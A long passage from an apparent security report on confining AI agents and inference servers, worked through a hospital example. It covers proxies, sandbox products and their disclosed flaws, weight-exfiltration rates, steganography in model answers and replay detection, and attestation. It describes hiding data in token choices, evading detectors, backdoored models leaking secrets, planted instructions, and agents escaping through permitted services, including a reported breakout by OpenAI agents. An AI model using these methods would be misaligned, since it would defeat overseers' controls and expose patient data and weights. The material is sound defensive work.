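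Such a proxy can also add credentials to a request. In the design that Cloudflare describes, a program in the sandbox sends its request without an access token. The proxy matches the destination to a token, adds the token and forwards the request, so the program has no token to leak. The proxy can also use a different token for each sandbox, log every request and block those that would change data. Anthropic's credential vault similarly keeps tokens away from the model's code.

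Cloudflare sells this service, but its objections to the alternatives are reasonable. A token in an environment variable is simple to set up, but the operator has to trust the sandbox with the token and replace it regularly. The sandbox could instead prove its identity and receive a short-lived token, but many outside services don't support this.

A planted program can still misuse a token it cannot see. The proxy will add the token to any request that fits the rules, so a program with access to the whole record system could fetch one patient's records after another. The hospital should therefore use a token that opens only the records this doctor may see. Limiting a program to requests that read data is also not enough, because the web address in such a request can carry data out.

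### Rules for the hospital

The hospital could give its runtime the following connections.

| Component | May contact | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inference server, while starting | Storage for the encrypted weights; key broker | Access ends before the first request |
| Inference server, while running | Gateway | Replies over a local socket |
| `get_record` | Record database | Fixed queries through a database proxy, which logs in with a read-only account |
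| `check_interaction` | Drug database | One type of request, with two codes from the hospital's drug list; the proxy adds the access key |
| `draft_letter` | Letter queue | May add a draft; only a doctor can send it |
| Charting tool | Nothing | The harness passes in the numbers and takes out the image |
| Harness | Gateway, the four tools, the doctor's chat window | No route to the internet |
| Anything else | Nothing | The firewall refuses and logs the attempt |

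Each tool should have its own connection to the proxy so that the charting tool cannot impersonate `check_interaction` to reach the drug database.

The charting tool runs whatever Python the model writes, so it gets the strictest network rule. The other tools are less dangerous because programmers wrote their code, but they need access to real services. Coding agents are harder to restrict because they run the model's code and usually also need software packages and a place to store their results. Their list of allowed destinations can still be short. For example, GitLab's automated agents can by default contact only the customer's own GitLab server.

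The rules don't cover the doctor's own computer. The doctor's browser loads any images in the model's answer, and those connections don't go through the outbound proxy. The hospital has to block images from external sites in the chat page itself.

### How a permitted service extends an agent's reach

An allowlist shows which services a sandbox can contact directly, but those services have connections of their own. Abeles, in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026), argues that administrators usually judge an entry by the data that could leave through it. They tend to forget that the destination is a program, which may have flaws. An agent that takes it over can reach everything that the program can reach:

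sandbox → package mirror → internet

A package mirror is an internal server that supplies software packages from public collections. Even if the mirror is the only entry on a sandbox's allowlist, a flaw in it could give the sandbox access to the whole internet. In July 2026, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face got out through a permitted internal service.

An agent can sometimes leak data without exploiting a flaw. Suppose the hospital's record system can email a patient's record to another clinic. If `get_record` could use every function of that system, a misled agent could use it to send records anywhere without contacting an outside address itself. The hospital's rules prevent this by limiting `get_record` to fixed database queries.

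Abeles, who works at the software company GitLab, recommends four measures for a package mirror:

- Block the functions that a sandbox never uses. A program that only downloads packages has no need for the mirror's administrative functions.
- Restrict the mirror's own outbound connections to the collections it copies from.
- Watch for anything unusual, such as long connections, large outbound transfers or a series of requests for packages that don't exist.
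- Protect every internal service that an untrusted program can reach as if it were on the public internet.

A sandbox with the model's code in it is not a trusted machine, yet many organisations protect internal services lightly because they assume only trusted machines can reach them. Abeles notes that a private network would not by itself have prevented the July incident, because the permitted service was already inside it. InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* (2026) adds that sensitive services should check the identity and permissions of each caller, wherever the request comes from.

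OpenHands, which makes a coding agent, goes further in *Agent Sandboxing* and advises against any outbound path, even through a proxy. Sandboxes would install packages from an internal mirror and use imitations of outside services. OpenHands claims that if someone compromised the mirror, the agent would fail but not escape. This is true only if the mirror has no route to the internet, and a mirror that fetches its own packages needs one. An administrator could instead copy reviewed packages onto it from another machine. Imitations are suitable for testing, but an agent that answers a doctor's questions about drugs needs access to the real drug database.

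### What OpenAI says it changed

OpenAI published its remedies in August 2026. In its technical report, OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' workloads already had no direct internet access, but that this was insufficient while they could reach shared services and other systems with a path out. OpenAI is now restricting both direct and indirect outbound access across its research clusters to approved destinations.

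Under its strictest rules, OpenAI bars high-risk workloads and untrusted code from direct and indirect internet access. The one exception is a service that supplies cached web content to workflows that need it. OpenAI decides case by case whether other research workloads may use this service, which can also fetch live pages for them.

OpenAI now requires untrusted code written by a model to run in a virtual machine. Separate network controls at the sandbox and in the cluster confine the code, and OpenAI designed them so that neither a workload nor a compromised service can loosen its own limits. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that these workloads can still reach. It has added monitoring for intrusions, data theft and unusual traffic volumes, and is building tools that use its own models to search for weaknesses.

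According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI aims to ensure that compromising a single workload or service is not enough to reach the internet. When OpenAI described this work, some research had resumed under the new controls, while other workloads still needed upgrades.

These changes address the weakness Abeles describes because they cover what the permitted services can reach. Live fetching is the most doubtful part, since each fetch sends at least a web address to the outside, and a program can hide data in that address. Reading a cached page sends nothing outside.

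The hospital could copy the idea of two separate controls by removing the charting tool's network interface and blocking the tool's machine at a firewall. The controls should not take their rules from the same file, because one mistake in that file could disable both.

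## Limiting what leaves through permitted channels

An inference server has to send out answers, so a list of permitted destinations cannot stop all outgoing data. An attacker who takes over the server can hide stolen data in those answers. The operator can limit the rate of outgoing data and check answers for tampering, but these measures help more against theft of a large model's weights, which can fill a terabyte, than against theft of a password, which takes only a few bytes.

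### How long it takes to copy the weights

At a steady rate, the calculation is simple:

time = size / rate

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, occupies 8 × 10¹² bits, or one terabyte. The table compares it with a 10,000-character patient record (80,000 bits) and a 256-bit encryption key.

| Outgoing rate | Weights | Patient record | Encryption key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | 80 microseconds | Under 1 microsecond |
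| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 8 milliseconds | 26 microseconds |
| 100 kbit/s | 2.5 years | 0.8 seconds | 2.6 milliseconds |

A slow theft of model weights gives the operator's staff time to notice it and disconnect the server. If the theft takes months or years, the model may be obsolete before the thief has all the weights, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*.

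The limit has to apply to the combined traffic of all the servers that hold the weights. If 10,000 servers each sent out a different part of the weights at 100 kbit/s, the total rate would be 1 Gbit/s and the theft would take 2.2 hours.

A thief can also compress the weights. Companies that compress models for everyday use need them to run quickly, but a thief can accept very slow decompression and repair some of the damage from compression with further training. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) shows that this allows much smaller files than ordinary compression. Shrinking the weights to a quarter of their size would reduce the 2.5 years in the table to less than eight months.

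### Hiding weights in ordinary answers

A busy service cannot set its limit as low as it likes, because customers need their answers. Suppose a service produces one million tokens a second from a vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens. It takes 17 bits to specify one token, so the answers have room for 17 million bits a second:

8 × 10¹² bits / 17,000,000 bits per second ≈ 470,000 seconds ≈ 5.4 days

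A limit of 10 Mbit/s would delay legitimate answers unless the operator compressed them first. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) suggests compressing answers because text compresses much better than model weights. It also proposes a stricter design in which the most capable model never writes to users. A weaker model writes the text and can query the stronger one, but each response to a query can contain only a limited number of bits.

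The same theft would take longer at the hospital because it has far less traffic. If its server produced 1,000 tokens a second, the theft would take about 15 years.

The figure of 5.4 days is also a worst case. To use all 17 bits, the attacker would have to choose every token freely, which would produce gibberish that a simple filter could catch. A careful attacker would use steganography, hiding the message in an answer that looks ordinary. For example, where the model is about equally likely to write "should" or "must", the attacker's software could write "should" for a 0 and "must" for a 1. The answer would read normally, and an accomplice who had asked the question could decode it.

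This is much slower. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, 2026) built such an attack for four open models and hid between 0.10 and 0.18 bits in each token. At 0.18 bits per token, the service generating a million tokens a second would leak the weights in about 1.4 years.

### Limits in practice

Much of the work on protecting weights builds on a 2024 report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for RAND. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, summarises it in *Securing AI Model Weights*. According to the summary, the report identifies 38 attack methods and defines five levels of security. Level 3 should stop criminal groups, and level 5 should plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* cites the report among its sources for limiting the total data that leaves a data centre,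 which caps how much any attack can steal. A list of controls from RAND recommends separating the systems that process weights from other systems and letting only authorised users store or transfer weights.

Anthropic announced limits on outgoing bandwidth in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the limits as preliminary and experimental. They restrict how much data can leave the environments that hold the model weights, and security systems can block traffic when an unusual volume suggests theft. Anthropic expected to lower the limits until stealing the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for someone who had broken into much of the company's systems. The company also said it might eventually have to keep the weights on networks with no outside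 connection.

Anthropic's announcement does not state the limit on the outbound data rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long it would take to steal the model weights. The ASL-3 protections were also not meant to stop state agencies that target Anthropic specifically, or employees with access to the systems that process the weights.

It is less clear how far the limits extend to the cloud companies that also run Claude. Anthropic requires these partners to have equivalent security, but the examples it has published, such as access controls, logging and penetration testing, don't include bandwidth limits. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that Claude's weights are in ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres, where Anthropic can hardly check who has physical access. The post infers this from where Claude is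 sold, not from any inspection.

Anthropic has since replaced the policy behind these protections with version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Preventing the theft of its models is still a goal in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The bandwidth limits may have become much stricter since 2025, so anyone relying on them would need to ask Anthropic for the current rate and which data centres it applies to.

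### Replaying answers to find hidden data

Rinberg and colleagues propose checking whether an answer is the one the model would have produced. For each position in an answer, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The server then picks a token using random-looking numbers computed from a starting value called a seed. Another machine with the same model, prompt and seed should pick nearly the same tokens. An attacker who changes tokens to carry data has to send tokens that differ from those the model would have produced.

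The check works as follows:

1. A separate server passes requests to the inference server and returns the answers. It logs each prompt, answer and seed, and lets out only answers that match a request.

2. An isolated verification server takes a random sample of the logs. It runs a trusted copy of the model over each prompt and answer to find which tokens the seed should have produced. Because the whole answer is already available, it can check every position in one pass, which is much cheaper than writing the answer again.

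3. The verification server scores how likely an honest server would have been to produce each token.

4. The security team investigates large discrepancies.

The third step requires a score because honest servers don't always produce identical results. Computers round numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and a GPU may change the order when it is busy. If two tokens are almost tied, this difference can change which one is chosen. In the paper's tests, about 2% of positions were uncertain in this way.

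A token with a good score is "safe". A token with a poor score is "suspicious" if it is among the model's eight most likely choices and "dangerous" if it is not. An attacker who avoids dangerous tokens has at most eight choices at a suspicious position, so the token there conveys at most 3 bits.

On the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, this reduced the data an attacker could send without detection to less than 0.5% of the original amount. With a terabyte of traffic a day, the time needed to send out a one-terabyte model rose from about one day to more than 200. The same reduction would lengthen the 5.4 days in the earlier example to about three years. The paper gives the false-positive rate as less than 1% in its abstract but 0.01% in its list of contributions, a large difference for a service that checks millions of tokens.

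The 200-fold improvement is also measured against an attacker who fills every bit of the traffic with stolen data. An attacker who was already hiding only 0.1 or 0.2 bits in each token would lose much less.

The operator doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the attacker can't predict the sample, alter the logs, choose the seeds or take over the verification server. The bound also doesn't cover other routes, such as varying the delay before each token to signal a 0 or a 1.

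Replay may also detect that an attacker altered an inference server after startup, which attestation would miss. The verification server could itself run in a TEE, so that attestation would show which checking program it had started.

### Combining evidence from many answers

Rinberg and colleagues left open how many suspicious tokens should trigger an alarm. The threshold matters because a patient attacker can change so few tokens that no single answer looks unusual, while a very sensitive alarm will eventually go off even when the server is honest.

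Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues address this with a running score that starts at 1, rises after answers with unusual mismatches, and falls after answers without them. An alarm sounds when the score reaches 200. As long as normal traffic resembles the traffic used to set up the test, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitoring continues. The test may need to be set up again if the users' prompts or the serving software change.

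Between 41% and 87% of normal answers, depending on the model, contained at least one mismatch, so the test considers how close the two leading tokens were as well as the number of mismatches. Rounding often explains a mismatch when the two tokens were nearly tied, but seldom when the leading token was well ahead.

Against an attacker who could not see the seed, the test raised an alarm in every simulated run, typically after 6 to 14 answers. It raised none in runs of 250 normal answers. The 2025 method, set to raise an alarm at the first dangerous token, missed this attack on all four models and raised a false alarm in every normal run. That setting came from the new paper, but the result shows that the 2025 method's scores need a better alarm rule before anyone can use them. Warr, who works at Anthropic, co-wrote both papers.

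An attacker who knows the seed can work out where the near-ties are and change tokens only there. On Qwen3-32B, the test still caught this attacker at 0.026 bits per token, after about 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it had not caught the attacker after 250 answers at 0.030 bits per token. Normal answers from that model contain more mismatches that rounding seldom explains, which makes the attacker's changes harder to detect.

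### Why small secrets still get out

At 0.030 bits per token, stealing the weights from the service that generates a million tokens a second would take more than eight years. But an attacker may want to leak much less, such as one patient's infection test result. An eight-digit patient number and a yes-or-no result need 28 bits, which would fit in fewer than 1,000 tokens, or three or four answers of the length tested. A 256-bit key would need about 30 answers.

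A leaked key can also be enough to steal the weights. Rinberg and colleagues note that someone who has copied an encrypted backup needs only the key to open it. A bandwidth limit on the inference server would not stop a thief who copied the developer's encrypted weights from cloud storage and then got the key out of the confidential VM. The developer should therefore restrict downloads from that storage and have the VM erase the key once it has decrypted the weights.

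Replay does not detect a leak when the model itself put the secret into the answer. If a planted instruction makes the model copy another patient's diagnosis into a letter, the verification server's replay will produce the same tokens, and the letter will pass the check.

Someone can also tamper with the model before the hospital installs it. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) describes a bank that runs an open model on its own machines to keep its data private. An attacker has trained the model to hide secrets from its prompts in its choice of ordinary words, and later decodes them from text the bank publishes. If the verification server used the same tampered model, its replay would match the original output and miss the leak.

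Trade secrets can also be small. A RAND report on protecting the methods behind AI models notes that, unlike weights, these methods can leak through a conversation or a visible screen.

### Protecting passwords and patient records

The most reliable protection is to keep a secret out of the runtime, as a separate vault does with passwords. The hospital can also limit the patient data on the server by fetching only the section of the record the task requires and deleting it when the request ends.

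The agent still needs some of the record to write a letter, so the hospital also has to control who receives the output. An attacker can use data hidden in the text only if they can see that text. On a public service, the attacker can be a customer. The hospital's answers go only to its own doctors, and its letters only to recipients in the register, so an outsider would need an accomplice or access to one of their accounts. Text that the hospital publishes, such as a patient leaflet, needs more caution because anyone can read it.

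Content checks are weaker but useful. Before a letter goes out, a program could search it for any other patient's name or number. This would catch exact copies of those identifiers, but an attacker could evade it by writing the number in words or encoding it in the phrasing. It would also miss another patient's diagnosis copied without a name. The doctor who approves the letter might notice the wrong diagnosis, but could not see a message hidden in the choice of words.

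For routine letters, the hospital could remove most of that choice by having the model select one of 16 approved letters and ordinary software fill in the drug and dose from the patient's record. Each selection could then carry at most 4 hidden bits, so the model would have to send at least seven letters to someone who knew the code to leak the infection result.

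## What agent sandbox products enforce and where they fail

The hospital could buy a sandbox for its charting tool instead of building one. Vendors describe their products in similar terms, but some products ship with the sandbox off by default, some leave some of the agent's tools outside it, and some run the agent unsandboxed when the sandbox cannot start.

Claude Code and Codex are coding agents that often run on a programmer's own computer. Claude Code builds its sandbox on Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, an open-source program that can also confine other software. GitLab's Duo Agent Platform uses the same runtime to confine agents that work on a customer's code. Customers who build their own agents can rent sandboxes from Cloudflare Sandboxes, Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore or Tensorlake, a specialist sandbox host.

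### What each boundary covers

Claude Code's sandbox uses operating-system rules to restrict shell commands. According to Anthropic, it is off by default and never covers the built-in tools that read files, edit files or fetch web pages. Claude Code itself checks those tools against permission rules. Local MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at certain points) have all the access of the user who started Claude Code. If the hospital limited shell commands to the drug database, the web-fetching tool could still contact other sites unless a separate rule blocked it.

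Anthropic's remedy is to run all of Claude Code inside a container, a virtual machine or the Sandbox Runtime. A user can also confine a single MCP server, which Agentic AI's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime* describes as the runtime's main purpose.

Codex applies similar rules to its shell tool, but they are on by default and let commands write only to the project folder and temporary folders. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* says that Codex always asks for approval before calling a tool on another server if the tool's developer has marked it as destructive. This protects against accidents more than attacks, because the developer of a malicious tool can leave the marking out.

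Both products also let some commands run outside the sandbox. OpenAI lets users write rules that allow chosen commands to do so. In Claude Code, the model can retry a command outside the sandbox after it fails inside. The user normally has to approve the retry, but no approval is needed if an existing rule permits the command or if Claude Code is in the mode that skips permission checks. An administrator can turn these retries off. Before version 2.1.285, a project's settings file could turn them back on for a user who had disabled them, so a downloaded project could loosen the sandbox.

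The rented products run the agent's code inside a virtual machine. AgentCore Runtime gives every session its own Linux microVM, according to *It's safe to close your laptop now* (2026), HKU SPACE AI Hub's repost of an Amazon article. Cloudflare also describes its sandbox as a virtual machine.

### Network defaults

Codex gives shell commands no network access by default. If the user turns access on, the connection is unrestricted unless they also turn on a separate proxy, which refuses any destination the user has not listed. The proxy also refuses hostnames that resolve to internal addresses. OpenAI describes this last check as best-effort and recommends another control at a lower layer if attackers may control the DNS answers.

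Commands in Claude Code's sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy outside the sandbox. The list of permitted sites starts empty, and the user decides about each new site when a command first requests it. But in the mode that skips permission checks, the proxy also allows unlisted sites, unless someone has locked the list or blocked the site by name. The proxy looks up a site's address only after approving its name, so a program cannot leak data through ordinary DNS lookups.

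The proxy doesn't decrypt requests by default, and it relies on the site name the program supplies. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox may therefore be able to reach an unlisted site through a permitted one. An experimental setting makes the proxy decrypt requests so that it can insert credentials, but doesn't add content filtering. A hospital that wants to inspect requests has to supply its own proxy.

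AgentCore's Code Interpreter, which runs code that an agent writes, has three network modes. Public mode has no restrictions. Sandbox mode is meant to permit access only to Amazon's S3 file storage. VPC mode puts the interpreter in a private network that the customer configures.

### Disclosed flaws and the vendors' replies

Amazon Web Services originally advertised the AgentCore Code Interpreter's sandbox mode as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026) reports that DNS queries still reached outside servers. Anyone who got code to run in the interpreter, for example through a planted instruction, could use these queries to control it remotely and extract data. BeyondTrust had praised the microVM's strong isolation, so a customer who checked only the boundary with the host would have missed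 the problem.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | BeyondTrust reports the flaw |
| 1 November 2025 | AWS installs a first fix, which it later withdraws |
| 23 December 2025 | AWS decides to change its documentation instead |
| 16 March 2026 | BeyondTrust publishes its findings |
| 15 April 2026 | AWS closes the channel |

AWS rated the flaw's severity 7.5 out of 10 but said publicly that its services were "operating as expected", because sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach S3. It pointed customers who wanted complete isolation to VPC mode. The later fix suggests that AWS could restrict lookups without giving up S3, and that its original objection was more about effort or compatibility than necessity.

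AWS's automatic check of customers' settings, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, rejects both sandbox mode and public mode for interpreters that customers configure themselves. VPC mode is not safe on its own either. Gebala, a cloud consultant who also writes an auditing tool, reports that it has a DNS gap too. Customers can control DNS lookups in this mode, but they have to set up the DNS firewall.

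Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime didn't properly enforce its network restriction when the list of permitted sites was empty, according to GitLab's *Anthropic Sandbox Runtime Incorrectly Implemented Network Sandboxing*. An operator who meant to block everything could have left a program able to contact outside sites. Anthropic fixed this in version 0.0.16. GitLab requires version 0.0.20 or later for custom images, which includes the fix.

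Willison (2026) highlights Anthropic's published account of its sandboxes, which describes risks the company had overlooked. One was that data could leave through a file service on Anthropic's own web address. As with the package mirror that Abeles describes, the danger came from what a trusted service could do.

### Where the credentials are

By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can read most of the computer, including files that contain passwords. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so the user has to name each file and environment variable. Commands also inherit any credentials in the environment, according to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*.

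The user can also mask a credential, so that the command receives a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value in requests to approved sites. If a file contains more than the secret, the user supplies a pattern to identify the secret. On Linux, if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable, so a typo in the pattern could expose the secret.

The web version of Claude Code keeps the GitHub token outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a proxy, also outside the sandbox, attaches the token only after checking that the agent is pushing its changes to the permitted branch.

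Codex's cloud version removes the customer's secrets before the agent starts. During set-up, the container has network access and can use the secrets to install software. The agent then works offline unless the customer has allowed internet access. A package installed during set-up could still steal a secret before Codex removes it, so the customer has to trust the packages.

The Code Interpreter in AgentCore runs under a role, a set of permissions to use the customer's other Amazon services, and code in the sandbox can use those permissions too. BeyondTrust found that the default role in a starter kit for AgentCore could read every S3 file store in the account and had full access to every stored secret. With that role, the DNS flaw would have exposed far more than the files in the sandbox. The hospital's charting tool receives its numbers from the harness, so its role needs none of these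 permissions.

### Cloudflare's outbound handlers

Cloudflare keeps credentials out of the sandbox with outbound handlers, small programs that the customer writes to process the sandbox's web requests. The handlers act as a decrypting proxy that can add a credential to a request, change it or refuse it. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* explains that the company creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the sandbox trust it. The authority's private key stays in a helper process outside the sandbox and is never used for another sandbox.

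Each sandbox has its own certificate authority, so a stolen key could be used to impersonate sites only to that sandbox. The customer still has to trust Cloudflare with the decrypted requests, because the handlers run on Cloudflare's machines. Cloudflare blocks unlisted sites only after the customer sets an allowlist. It describes handlers for web requests but doesn't say whether they also control DNS lookups, which matters given the AgentCore flaw.

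The customer's program can also replace a handler while the sandbox is running. For example, Cloudflare recommends cutting off network access once the sandbox has installed its packages.

Tensorlake offers a similar feature and describes a banking agent that works in four phases. The agent first gets trusted material, then uses an approved tool, then works on data in full isolation, and finally enters "controlled recovery". Each phase has its own complete network policy. The sandbox keeps its files and running programs throughout, so a hostile program could collect data during the isolated phase and try to send it out if the last phase opens any connection.

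Rules that can change during a session are a problem for anyone who wants proof that a rule stayed in force. Suppose the hospital could show the model's developer a signed record that the charting tool's sandbox blocked all web requests at nine o'clock. Five minutes later, the hospital's program could install a handler that permits everything. The record would still be accurate for nine o'clock, but the developer couldn't rely on it for the rest of the session.

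A handler may not enforce a fixed rule even if nobody replaces it. It can read its list of permitted sites from a parameter or query a database for each request, so its decisions could change while the hash of its code stayed the same. The developer would need evidence about the handler, the data it reads, and the program with authority to replace it.

A simpler solution would be a lock that allows the rules to become stricter during a session but never looser. Cloudflare doesn't describe one.

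### When GitLab's sandbox cannot start

Claude Code's sandbox fails open by default, meaning that commands run without it if it can't start. This happens when a required program is missing or the computer runs Windows without its Linux subsystem. Administrators can make it fail closed by setting `failIfUnavailable`, which causes Claude Code to exit instead.

GitLab documents its own fallback in more detail. Its agents carry out tasks called flows on a runner, a machine that runs jobs for a software project. According to GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* and a related GitLab blog post, a flow starts as follows:

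1. The runner starts a container from GitLab's standard image or from one that the project chooses.

2. The project's set-up script runs, if there is one. It runs outside the sandbox.

3. The job looks for a command called `srt`, which starts Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, and tests whether it can create a sandbox.

4. If the test succeeds, the flow runs inside the sandbox. By default, it can contact only the container itself, the machine that hosts the container, the customer's GitLab server and GitLab's agent service.

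5. If the test fails, the job writes a warning in its log and runs the flow anyway. GitLab's network and file rules no longer apply, so the flow can contact anything the runner can.

GitLab chose this fallback so that flows would keep working. A sandbox can block legitimate work. In June 2026, for example, new projects with the default set-up could not start flows while the sandbox was active. GitLab's *Duo Agent Platform workflows fail to start* (2026) attributes this to a change in the default configuration, combined with a type of connection that the sandbox's proxy didn't support.

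Because of the fallback, a flow can run unprotected and still finish without an error, as GitLab points out. Someone has to read the job's log to find out. People are less likely to do that with scheduled automations, a test feature that GitLab (2026) announced in November and that can start flows as often as every 15 minutes with nobody present. A new page lists which runs succeeded and why others failed, but an unprotected run that completes its task would presumably appear as a success.

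GitLab 19.6, announced on 19 November 2026, includes a setting called "Don't run flows when the sandbox is unavailable". With this setting on, the job fails if it cannot find `srt` or create the sandbox. An administrator can apply the setting to a whole GitLab server, and an owner can apply it to a top-level group of projects. A project's configuration file cannot turn it off.

The rule doesn't cover the set-up script, which runs before the sandbox exists. GitLab's *Security considerations for flow execution* warns that the script can access the credentials of whoever started the flow, including a GitLab token and a password for the project's code. A contractor who changed the script could run commands with the credentials of every programmer who later started a flow in the project. GitLab reads the script only from the project's main branch, and it recommends requiring a security reviewer's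 approval for any change.

Someone who can change the project can also defeat the check. The check looks for a command named `srt`, but a project's own image or set-up script can determine which program has that name. GitLab says it cannot guarantee isolation in these cases. The setting therefore protects against accidents, such as a forgotten package, much better than against deliberate evasion.

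GitLab's better suggestion is a firewall on the runner's host or network rules in the system that manages the containers. Neither depends on anything inside the job. The hospital should use one of these alongside the new setting, and restrict who can change images and setup scripts.

Even when the sandbox starts, its network list may allow too many destinations. GitLab has an optional list of more than 100 recommended domains, most of them for software packages. The list includes GitHub and the storage services of Amazon and Google, where an attacker can open an account. GitLab warns that data could leave through these sites. An administrator can leave the list off and stop projects from adding their own destinations.

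GitLab handles errors more strictly in another part of the same product. GitLab's *Agent tool governance* explains that administrators can allow a tool, deny it or require approval for it. If the service that supplies these rules keeps failing, the agent gets no tools. But the agent may always use a tool that has no rule, so the hospital would have to set the rules before it could benefit from the strict error handling.

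### Evidence and undocumented answers

None of the six products has a documented way to get hardware evidence for its sandbox. Customers can run Claude Code, Codex and GitLab runners on their own machines, so the hospital could put any of these in a confidential VM and collect evidence for that VM. With Cloudflare, AgentCore and Tensorlake, only the provider could supply the evidence.

Evidence about the installed software would still not show whether GitLab's sandbox was active. If the runner's settings prevented the sandbox from starting, the approved container image would run the flow without protection. The evidence would have to include those settings, the "unavailable" rule and the image's own copy of `srt`.

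In the table, "not stated" means that the vendor's cited documents don't contain the answer. The customer should ask the vendor or run a test before relying on that protection.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Cloudflare Sandboxes | AgentCore Code Interpreter | GitLab Duo Agent Platform | Tensorlake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Operating-system rules on shell commands | Operating-system rules locally; container in the cloud | Virtual machine | MicroVM | Operating-system rules inside a container | Not stated |
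| Outbound traffic refused by default | Sandbox is off; once on, user approves new sites | Yes | Only after customer sets an allowlist | Depends on the mode | Yes, if the sandbox starts | Not stated |
| DNS | Proxy looks up approved names only | No network by default; best-effort check in optional proxy | Not stated | Fixed in sandbox mode; customer's task in VPC mode | Not stated | Not stated |
| Encrypted requests inspected | Not by default | Not stated | Yes | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
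| Credentials | Readable unless user protects them | Cloud secrets removed before agent starts | Outside, if customer uses handlers | Code can use the role's permissions | Set-up script sees user's tokens; flow sees those it needs | Not stated |
| Tool servers | Local ones run outside | Enforce their own limits | Not stated | Not stated | Unlisted external ones blocked | Not stated |
| Start-up scripts | Hooks run outside | Cloud set-up runs online, with secrets | Inside, under rules the customer sets | Not stated | Outside | Not stated |
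| If the sandbox cannot start | Fails open; can be set to fail closed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Fails open; can be set to fail closed since 19.6 | Not stated |
| Hardware evidence for the sandbox | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

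## Proving to an outsider that tools and network are restricted

Proving to the model's developer that the hospital's agent has only three tools and can reach only a short list of addresses requires evidence of more than the software that a machine started. The tool list and network rules are usually settings that an administrator can change after startup, and a proxy or firewall on another machine may enforce some of them.

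Researchers have built prototypes that solve parts of this problem, but Forough and colleagues find that no established framework yet combines them into a complete system for agents.

### What the evidence has to cover

Suppose the hospital runs the inference server, the harness and the three tools in one confidential VM. When the harness starts, it reads the tool list from a file on the operator's storage. If no program hashes that file, the operator can add a shell tool to it without changing the evidence. To prevent this, a measured program has to hash the file, extend a register with the hash and give the harness the copy it hashed. If the harness read the file from storage again, the operator could swap it between the two reads.

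Anything else that can widen the agent's reach needs similar treatment.

| Part | Where it usually is | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Harness and tool programs | VM's disk image | Their hashes in the evidence |
| Tool list and schemas | Configuration file | A hash from before the harness uses them |
| Rules about permitted calls | Configuration file or database | Hashes of the rules and of the program that applies them |
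| Set-up scripts and environment variables | Whoever starts the VM supplies them | Their hashes, or a program that refuses them |
| Outbound proxy and its allowlist | Often another machine | Evidence from that machine, or a proxy inside the VM |
| Firewall on the host | Operator's machine | Other assurance, because the VM's evidence doesn't cover it |
| Tool servers | Other organisations' machines | Evidence from each server, or rules that assume it is hostile |
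| Remote login and updates | VM's disk image | Neither, unless every change produces a new measurement |

The simplest way to make a network rule provable is to enforce it inside the VM. Data from a program in the VM has to pass through the VM's kernel to reach the network. If the measured kernel accepts outbound traffic only from the measured proxy, the developer doesn't need to know how the operator set up the rest of the data centre.

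A firewall on the host is still useful because it keeps working if an attacker takes over the VM's kernel. But the developer has only the operator's word that the firewall exists. If the operator is working with the attacker, no control outside the VM will stop the data from leaving.

### Omega: checking every tool call inside a confidential VM

The research system that comes closest to what the developer wants is Omega, which Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, designed for AMD SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100. It puts many agents in one confidential VM, because starting a separate VM for each agent took about 18 seconds. AMD's processors can divide a confidential VM into privilege levels. Omega's design reserves the highest level for a small monitor, puts the program that manages the agents below it, and gives the agents and the model the lowest. A request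 goes through these steps:

1. The processor measures the monitor when the VM starts. The monitor acts as a software TPM for everything that starts after it, and start-up stops if a measurement is wrong.

2. Omega checks the GPU's evidence. The user then sends a nonce and receives a report signed by the AMD processor. The report contains the nonce, a hash of the GPU's evidence and a hash of the key for the connection.

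3. Omega fetches the agent's code, the model and the agent provider's policy from a trusted registry and measures each of them.

4. The agent runs in a compartment with no network or disk access of its own. To call a tool or another agent, it has to go through the managing program, which compares the call with the policy and either forwards it or returns an error.

5. When the agent finishes, Omega measures the request, the user's own policy and the result. It combines these with the stored measurements in a new report and returns the relevant part of a tamper-evident log.

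The paper calls this differential attestation because the last step measures only what is new. Measuring and attesting took 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 seconds for the model, 1.6 seconds for the agent and about 0.2 seconds for the request and result.

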